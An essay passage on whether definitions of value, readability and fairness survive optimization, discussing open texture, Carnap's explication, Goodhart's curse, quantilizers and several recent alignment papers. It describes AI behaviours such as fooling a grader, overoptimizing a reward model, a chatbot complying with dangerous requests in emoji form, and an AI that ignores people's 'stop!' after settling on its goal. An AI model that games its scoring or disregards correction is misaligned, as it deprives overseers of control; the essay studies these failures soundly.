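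Friedrich Waismann gave a general reason to expect such gaps in *Verifiability* (1945). Suppose an animal that everyone would call a cat grows to an enormous size or comes back to life after dying. People might not know whether to keep calling it a cat, and they couldn't work it out from how they had used the word before. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people are already unsure about many piles. "Gold" isn't vague in practice, but people would become unsure if they found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. No definition can remove every such doubt in advance, because nobody can foresee all the cases.

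Open texture rarely causes trouble in daily life, because strange cases, such as a cat growing to an enormous size, seldom occur. An optimizer with a large search space is much more likely to reach cases that nobody foresaw. Some strange cases are still clear, though. Most readers have never seen a page of unconnected syllables, but they can tell at once that it isn't easy to read.

Many people feel equally sure about euphoric tissue. A reader of Alexander's essay raised this as an objection, arguing that if Alexander had no definite moral view about extreme cases, he would be indifferent to them instead of horrified. Another reader answered that a strong first reaction isn't yet a judgment. Someone may recoil from killing cute animals in particular, then decide after some thought that cuteness is irrelevant. A person can also think hard about a case that provokes strong feelings and still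 have no considered judgment.

Edouard Machery gives a reason to distrust such reactions in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Philosophers often test a theory by asking what people would say about an unusual case. Machery argues that the answers are unreliable because these cases separate features that normally occur together. People can ordinarily recognize knowledge, responsibility or happiness by any of several signs, since the signs nearly always agree. When the signs conflict, the answer can depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording, the order of the questions or the culture of the person answering. Machery concludes that philosophers should mostly suspend judgment about these cases.

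Nozick's machine is a case of this kind, because it provides the feeling of achievement and friendship without either. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard told people they were already in such a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Roughly half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives. This suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in is a preference for one's present life, whatever it is. It doesn't show that reality is unimportant to people, since the other half chose to leave a pleasant life they knew for one they knew nothing about.

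Machery's argument doesn't support the optimizer's choice. If people can't reliably judge euphoric tissue, their horror is weak evidence that it is bad. But people trusted the pleasure score only because it agreed with their judgments of ordinary cases, so the score is no better evidence that the tissue is good. For the same reason, a high phi is weak evidence that a grid of logic gates is conscious.

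The gap in the concept is also narrower than it first appears. The concept may not determine whether a small patch of euphoric nervous tissue would be good in an otherwise unchanged world. But an unlimited optimizer would turn all matter into such tissue, killing the billions of people now alive. Whatever the tissue itself is worth, people can judge those deaths without a theory of unusual cases, and the concept covers much of what would be lost.

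### Extending the concept

People often deal with open texture by revising a concept when a new case comes up. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death. Doctors once treated a stopped heart as death, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always followed. Once patients with stopped hearts could recover, people adopted a definition based on the brain, but a police robot given the old definition would have arrested heart surgeons for murder. People might have to revise the definition again if medicine learns to rebuild brains.

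Franklin and colleagues call the breakdown of such correlations *model splintering*, and they think it can happen to every concept outside mathematics. Their remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend a concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They argue that an AI system must be able to do this with its goals. For example, programs trained to play a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run right and ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

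Everyone who watched the game knew that the goal was the coin. Death was a harder case, but people could see patients wake up and walk about, which made it clear that a stopped heart had only ever been a sign of what mattered. No comparable evidence shows which part of happiness matters and which is only a sign of it. Definitions based on positive emotion and on satisfaction with life both preserve much of the meaning. Deciding which preserves "as much as possible" requires a way to measure meaning, which Franklin and colleagues don't provide.

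The pace at which new cases arrive also matters. Doctors, courts and parliaments revised the concept of death over decades, one kind of case at a time, and each revision could draw on experience with the last. Franklin and colleagues recommend that AI systems keep learning after release, which would help if new cases arrived gradually. An optimizer that went straight to the highest-scoring outcome would present people with all the new cases at once, possibly too late to revise anything.

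### Settling the matter by reflection

Perhaps the concept gives no answer yet, but people would reach one if they thought about it long enough. Reflection does change minds, as in the example of the cute animals. One of Alexander's commenters was confident that it would also lead people to agree, because anyone who traced their reasons back far enough would end up at the quality of their own experiences. Another commenter in the same thread replied that this wasn't what everyone cared about, so reflection had not produced agreement there.

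Alexander thinks his problem arises only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions can say that we should simply do what is right. That person would still have to find out what is right in extreme cases, where, if Machery is correct, the judgments philosophers usually rely on are least trustworthy.

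Reflection may also lead to more than one conclusion. Alexander has intuitions that favor following both the red line and the green line, so he is repelled by where either leads on its own. Whether he finally chose one might depend on which arguments he heard first. An AI system that helped people reflect could then influence the result through its choice of arguments, and nobody has found a clear way to distinguish that from manipulation.

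### Staying where the accounts agree

A third response is to avoid the extreme cases. Another commenter on Alexander's essay had stopped answering questions about such cases, like whether he would kill himself to save a thousand babies from a thousand years of torture. He thought that anyone who proposes a moral theory should also describe the worlds in which it works and explain how to stay in them. Chemists similarly restrict a generator to molecules for which their predictors are reliable.

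One commenter suggested a more exact version, which is to scale several accounts of what is good so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then choose the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Suppose the present state of the world scores 0 on all three accounts. Curing a painful disease scores 3 for pleasure, 2 for desires and 2 for the list, while putting everyone in Nozick's machine scores 50, −5 and −10. The machine has the higher average, 11.7 compared with 2.3, but its lowest score is −10 and the cure's is 2, so the rule selects the cure.

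The commenter thought this rule would at least guarantee a result no worse than the ordinary world, but it does so only by the standards of the accounts on the list. If all of them omit something important, the optimizer can sacrifice it without lowering any score, just as three molecule classifiers trained on similar data can share an error. Adding more accounts reduces this risk, but each new one can also block a good result. For example, including an account on which all medicine is wrong would rule out the cure. Someone therefore has to decide which accounts are reasonable enough to include, though people can do this by looking at ordinary cases, where their judgment is most reliable.

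Following the rule also means giving up any outcome outside the range where the accounts agree, including lives that might be far better than any so far. Nobody can say how large this loss is without an account that holds outside that range. The loss may well be worth accepting while so much remains to be done that is good on every account, such as curing diseases and ending hunger.

But one review of Alexander's essay argues that since about 1800, technology has been creating situations in which rival moral ideas disagree, and that these get harder to avoid every decade. Factory farming and drugs that act directly on the brain, for example, raise questions that hardly anyone faced a few centuries ago. A rule that kept an optimizer to familiar cases would slow the arrival of such situations, but people would still have to extend their concepts to the new cases they create themselves.

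## Robustness under optimization as a criterion of adequacy

Restricting an optimizer to familiar cases protects people from a bad definition, but it also gives up whatever lies beyond those cases. Anyone who wants to let the optimizer search more widely needs to know whether the definition can withstand that search. A test of the definition therefore has to account for the optimizer too.

### The criterion

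Suppose a search examines a set S of options and returns w, the option in S with the highest score on an explicatum e. The explicatum is robust to within δ if

(highest V of any option in S) − V(w) ≤ δ

If several options tie for the highest score, the inequality must hold for each of them, because the search could return any of them. The designer has to specify four things before applying the test.

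- The search space contains every option the optimizer could reach, such as three honest drafts or all possible strings of characters.
- The strength of the search determines how much of that space S covers. An exhaustive search covers all of it. A weaker one covers a sample, and the inequality then has to hold on average.
- The role is what the search does with the score and what people want from the result. Minimizing mutual information protects a secret, but maximizing it doesn't ensure a useful representation.
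- The tolerance δ is the loss that people are willing to accept.

The left side is the regret when the search is exhaustive. When the search is weaker, the formula compares the winner only with the options that the search examined. A search that examines a single option may return a bad one, but the definition doesn't cause that failure.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives an example that shows why the strength of optimization matters. An agent estimates the value of ten actions and picks the one with the highest estimate. Five are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent will pick one of the bad actions about nine times in ten, for an average loss of 27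 compared with picking a good one. With only one action of each kind, it would pick the bad one 38 per cent of the time and lose 11.5 on average.

Stating δ as a number requires a unit for V. Where people can only rank options, the designer can instead set a benchmark, such as requiring the winner to be at least as good as the status quo. Neth's actual proxy loss is based on the same comparison.

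### Whether Carnap's requirements already include it

Read literally, Carnap's similarity requirement doesn't imply that a definition must be robust under optimization. It requires an explicatum to fit most of the cases in which people have used the old concept so far. An optimizer may select one of the rare exceptions this allows, or a case nobody has encountered.

Brun argues for a different reading, based on Carnap's later writings. On this reading, the new concept must be able to replace the old one where the task requires it, regardless of how many cases they share. The two concepts need not apply to any of the same things. For example, mathematicians have defined the number two in different ways, as one set or as another. At least one of these sets can't be what people previously meant by "two", yet people can use either in place of the old concept.

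In Brun's procedure, the explicator first states the task and then the conditions the new concept must meet. These conditions can cover hypothetical cases, and some conditions can be absolute. For instance, a definition of hardness that made diamonds soft would fail, whatever its other merits. If the task is to guide an optimizer, the relevant cases are those the optimizer can bring about, so similarity requires robustness.

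Brun reserves the word "explication" for concepts that serve a theory. He classes changes with purely practical aims, such as a law that makes everyone an adult at 18, as other kinds of conceptual re-engineering. In that usage, a goal for an AI system usually isn't an explication. This is mostly a difference in labels, because every kind of re-engineering has to preserve the useful functions of the old concept. But it may help explain why Carnap didn't need the robustness criterion, since people change their behaviour to meet a definition when a law or a reward depends on it, but rarely to meet a scientific one. Age works well in a law partly because people can't make themselves older.

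Fruitfulness also leads to robustness under optimization as a criterion if it is measured by the goals for which people introduced the concept. A definition introduced as a goal is then fruitful only if pursuing it gets people what they wanted. Carnap instead measured fruitfulness by the number of general statements in which a concept appears. This measure supports the criterion less, because Phi could appear in any number of theorems and an agent maximizing it might still build grids of logic gates.

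Similarity and fruitfulness conflict, because a new concept has to match the old one enough to be about the same thing, but people learn something new from it only where the two differ. This conflict matters especially for optimizers, which people use partly to find options whose merits they would have missed. A high score for a strange option may be a discovery or an error, and people's first reactions don't settle which. The criterion therefore has to measure V by people's judgment after they have examined an option. For example, a molecule that no chemist would have thought of causes no loss if it turns out to be a good drug.

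Carnap's requirements already cover robustness under optimization if one relates them to the definition's purpose. The criterion is still worth stating separately because people usually check similarity on familiar cases, and the Flesch formula passes that check.

### Choosing a measure by its purpose

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, describe how to choose measures for assessing the effects of AI systems. They begin by asking why it is valuable to have the concept. For fairness, they suggest the main reason is that it guides how people treat one another and so promotes harmony and trust. The assessor then picks the interpretation of the concept that best serves this function in the given situation, and finally a measure that tracks what matters under that interpretation.

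The main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. One measure of fairness, demographic parity, requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Another compares the groups' false positive rates, here the share of people unable to repay who get a loan anyway. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which optimizing for both accuracy and demographic parity harmed the disadvantaged group. The bank gave people in that group many loans they couldn't afford, and defaulting left them worse off than a refusal would have.

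For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 80 in A and 50 in B can repay a loan. The bank knows which applicants can repay and approves them first. A repaid loan benefits the borrower by 1, and a default harms the borrower by 4.

| Loans approved | Approval rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Wrong decisions | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who can repay | 80% and 50% | 0% and 0% | 0 | +50 |
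| 80 in each group | 80% and 80% | 0% and 60% | 30 | −70 |
| 50 in each group | 50% and 50% | 0% and 0% | 30 | +50 |
| None | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 130 | 0 |

If the bank must approve equal shares of each group and otherwise minimizes wrong decisions, the second and third policies tie, although one is far worse for group B. If it must instead have equal false positive rates, minimizing wrong decisions leads to the first policy. Requiring equal rates alone would not be enough, because a bank that lends to nobody also has equal rates.

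Buijsman and Veluwenkamp justify the choice of false positives with John Rawls's principle that inequalities must benefit the worst-off. Unaffordable loans harm borrowers most, so the measure should track those. In medical diagnosis, it might have to track missed illnesses instead. Choosing a measure by its purpose identifies the errors that matter most, but it doesn't replace a test under optimization, since the evidence against demographic parity came from simulating lenders that optimized for it.

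### Ways of checking

The simplest test is to look for a counterexample. Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) presents this as a game with two roles, both of which one researcher can play. The builder makes a proposal, such as a definition, and the breaker describes a case where it would go wrong. The builder then revises the proposal, and the game continues.

A single good counterexample shows that a definition fails as a goal for any search that would select that counterexample. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the definition is adequate, because random checks can easily miss the few options that a search would pick. Someone who deliberately looks for high-scoring failures does better than random sampling, but tests the definition only against searches about as strong as their own.

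The breaker also has to look for the highest-scoring outcomes rather than check that good outcomes score well, because good outcomes can score well even when the highest-scoring one is bad. Arbital points out that making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, so that outcome scores fairly well on a count of smiles. But the outcome with the most smiles consists of tiny molecular smiley faces and contains no happiness.

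For a simple formula like the Flesch score, which is based on arithmetic with sentences and syllables, people can work out the highest-scoring option directly. This shows what an exhaustive search of a given space would return, but not what a weaker search would. If a score ranks the best option first and a thousand harmful ones directly below it, an exhaustive search returns the best option, but a search of a random tenth of the options misses it nine times in ten and then almost certainly returns a harmful one. For a reward model with billions of parameters, nobody can work out the maximum, so developers have to search for it and may miss it.

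A mathematical proof can cover every option, including ones nobody has imagined. For example, the data processing inequality covers anything an adversary might compute from a recording. But such a proof needs an exact statement of what people want. Engineers can do this for a leak, because an adversary's chance of guessing the secret is a number. Nobody has an exact statement of what makes a life good, so a theorem about a happiness score would have to assume something about it. A proof also stops applying when its assumptions fail, such as when a forecast influences the event it predicts.

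Wentworth's case for True Names rests partly on deriving a definition from conditions that only one formula satisfies, as Shannon did. If V meets those conditions throughout the search space, the formula must be V and there is no regret. However, people have to judge whether V meets them, and they do so mostly from familiar cases. For example, someone has to decide whether Heitzig and Potham's rule for adding up power across unrelated situations is right for situations unlike any so far. A derivation still helps, because people can examine a few simple conditions one at a time more easily than a whole formula. But it supports using the definition only for purposes the conditions address, and Shannon's conditions didn't address what makes a representation useful.

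### Agents that don't look for the highest score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the demand for robust scores depends on the mistaken assumption that an AI system has to work by having one part propose plans, having a second part called the grader score them, and carrying out the plan with the highest score. Turner agrees that such a system would tend to find plans that fool the grader, but he denies that anyone has to build one. In one of his examples, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. If the child cares only about how she rates his behaviour, he has a reason to deceive her, which he would not have if he cared about working hard, even if his idea of hard work were imperfect.

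An agent can plausibly want something without searching for whatever best matches its idea of that thing. People who love their families don't look for the situation that would most strongly convince them their families are well. A safe AI system might therefore be possible even if nobody writes down a robust definition of human values.

But a grader used in training may still need to be robust, because training is itself a search for high scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answers eventually got worse without the language models having to plan to fool the reward model. Even an agent that doesn't want to fool itself will tend to choose plans it has overestimated if it compares many plans using imperfect estimates, as in the example of the ten actions. Turner answers that a sensible agent would foresee this and avoid such a wide search. That would weaken the search, so the definition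 wouldn't need to be as robust.

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued in the same year that learned concepts may be accurate enough, despite the fear that an AI system's idea of human values would be missing something essential. Programs that learn to generate pictures of faces don't leave out the nose, although nobody gave them a definition of a face.

Grace's example of programs that generate faces is good evidence that machine learning can capture a complicated concept that nobody has defined. But these programs mostly produce typical faces, and learned concepts are most reliable for typical cases. Searching for the image that a face detector scores highest is a different task, which a commenter on Arbital's entry connects to adversarial examples, inputs adjusted until a neural network misjudges them. The commenter suggests that problems arise when a score depends on learned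 features and the optimizer can adjust the input in many ways.

The same commenter makes a more speculative point that supports Grace. An agent that optimized a friend's values instead of one's own would probably do less damage than an agent that optimized a faulty learned score, because friends recognize much the same features and only weigh them differently. If that is right, an AI system's concepts might be good enough without matching anyone's exactly, but they would have to resemble people's concepts in unfamiliar cases too, which accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't establish.

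### Quantilizers

Another response is to weaken the optimizer. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, starts from a trusted distribution of options, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, such as the top 1 per cent.

The method limits harm even if the score is completely wrong. An option with probability p under the trusted distribution gets a probability of at most p/q. As long as harm is never negative, expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q, which is 100 for the top 1 per cent. Picking the best of n random options similarly limits the increase to a factor of n, because the chance that any particular option is among the n is at most n × p.

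The chatbot that complies with dangerous requests in emoji style is an example. The learned reward is 2 for an emoji answer, 1 for a refusal and 0 for complying in plain English, and the starting model is the trusted distribution.

| How the chatbot picks a response | Refuses | Complies in plain English | Complies in emoji style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
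| At random from the top 1% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Highest reward only | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moderate selection works best here. It removes the common failure, which the reward model scores low, and keeps emoji answers rare even though they score high. Selecting only the top 1 per cent makes emoji answers 100 times as likely, which is the largest increase possible at that level of selection.

The guarantee is useful only against harms that are very rare under the trusted distribution. If people cause some disaster once in 10,000 choices, a 1 per cent quantilizer could cause it once in 100. The guarantee also covers only a single choice. An agent that makes ten such choices in a row could make a particular sequence of actions up to 100^10 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The agent could instead choose a whole plan at once, but then good plans must be common enough in the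 trusted distribution for the top 1 per cent to be useful.

Arbital warns that any definition of mild optimization may have loopholes that let a lot of optimization back in. For example, an option in the top 1 per cent might be to start another program that maximizes the score without restraint. The mathematical limit still holds, but its usefulness depends on how accurately people estimate the frequency of such options in the trusted distribution.

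### An unknown breaking point

The objections so far suggest that a robust definition may be unnecessary. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues instead that nobody can know in advance how much optimization a definition will withstand.

Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model never fully achieves its objective, because it can't represent every possible function, its data are limited, and training stops before reaching the optimum. The objective also only approximates what the developers want. Using El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka's results on heavy tails, they argue that whether further optimization helps depends mainly on whether the error has a heavier tail than true value. Nobody can write true value as a formula, so nobody can determine the tails or the point at which optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI must limit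 optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

The points about training and objectives are correct, but they show only that the error is never zero. If the error is tiny for every option, optimization can do little damage. Maier and colleagues answer that without a mathematical description of the error, nobody can tell whether it is harmless or dangerous.

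The claim about tails is less secure. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results cover only particular families of distributions. They think harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because human preferences are complex, so the error can grow in many directions. But more sources of error don't necessarily make the tail of the total error heavier. For example, the sum of a hundred independent, normally distributed errors is also normally distributed. Even light-tailed errors can favour bad options, so light tails wouldn't ensure safety.

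Even without a formula for V, people can learn something about the breaking point by judging samples of high-scoring options and checking whether quality is still rising. Gao and colleagues predicted the effect of a much stronger search in this way, although they used a gold model to do the judging. Such evidence can't guarantee anything about searches much stronger than those people have tried, so Maier and colleagues are right that no one can be certain of the breaking point. Developers may still be able to make a reasonable estimate.

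The proposed remedy of stopping optimization early faces a similar difficulty, because nobody can say how early to stop without knowing where the score fails. Less optimization is probably safer, but the argument doesn't establish that any particular amount is safe. A quantilizer's limit has the advantage of depending on how often the trusted distribution leads to harm, which people have some chance of estimating, rather than on where the score fails.

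### Definitions that stop changing

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a fixed definition of human values can't by itself keep an AI system aligned with them as it becomes more capable and independent. The argument combines three philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, since someone may prefer an answer out of conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure. And an AI system may change the world so much that the terms of its definition no longer fit.

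Spizzirri's example of the last problem is an AI system trained to be transparent, which at first means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original definition doesn't distinguish between them because nobody had needed to.

According to Spizzirri, the known remedies undermine one another. Designers can respect conflicting values by giving the system several objectives, but the system then has to choose between them, and data about people's choices can't determine how it should. The meaning of the objectives may also change. In this view, the problem starts when a definition stops changing in response to what it governs. A fixed definition is often adequate for a limited tool that people supervise.

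Anyone who learns values from evidence, including a child, faces the gap between facts and values, so it isn't a weakness specific to fixed definitions. The criterion defines V as people's judgment of an option after they have examined it. No test of a definition can remove the further worry that those judgments may be mistaken.

Values without a common measure challenge the criterion more directly, because V may then not be a single number, which would leave the regret undefined. A weaker version of the criterion avoids this problem by requiring only that no available option be clearly better than the winner. An insurance notice made of meaningless syllables still fails, because a readable notice is clearly better. Spizzirri objects that choosing between conflicting objectives requires hidden weights, an arbitrary decision or constant human judgment. But an arbitrary decision seems acceptable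 if neither option is clearly worse.

The changing meaning of terms is the most serious of the three problems, because both the search space and people's understanding of V can change while the optimizer runs. A test before release may then cover the wrong options. Not every definition goes out of date this way. After a device has been in use for years, zero mutual information will still mean that a recording reveals nothing, though engineers may have to include new channels. Spizzirri acknowledges that the argument covers only known remedies and doesn't prove that every fixed definition must fail.

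Spizzirri argues that regular retraining isn't enough, because the system still optimizes a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, develop through continuing interaction with people. Whether anyone can build such a system is an open question.

Arbital describes how a less ambitious form of openness could fail. An AI system's designers define what people value in terms of human brains, and the system treats its current goal as an estimate of that target. While it knows little about brains, it learns from people's objections. Later it scans a brain and concludes that, by the designers' definition, people should get heroin. People shout "stop!", but the system no longer learns anything about its target from their objections.

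Spizzirri could reply that this target was fixed all along and only the system's knowledge of it changed. If people's reactions, such as shouting, could always revise the goal itself, those reactions would still count. But a system that optimized for its current goal could then satisfy that goal better by influencing people's reactions. The rule for revising the definition would also have to be robust under optimization.
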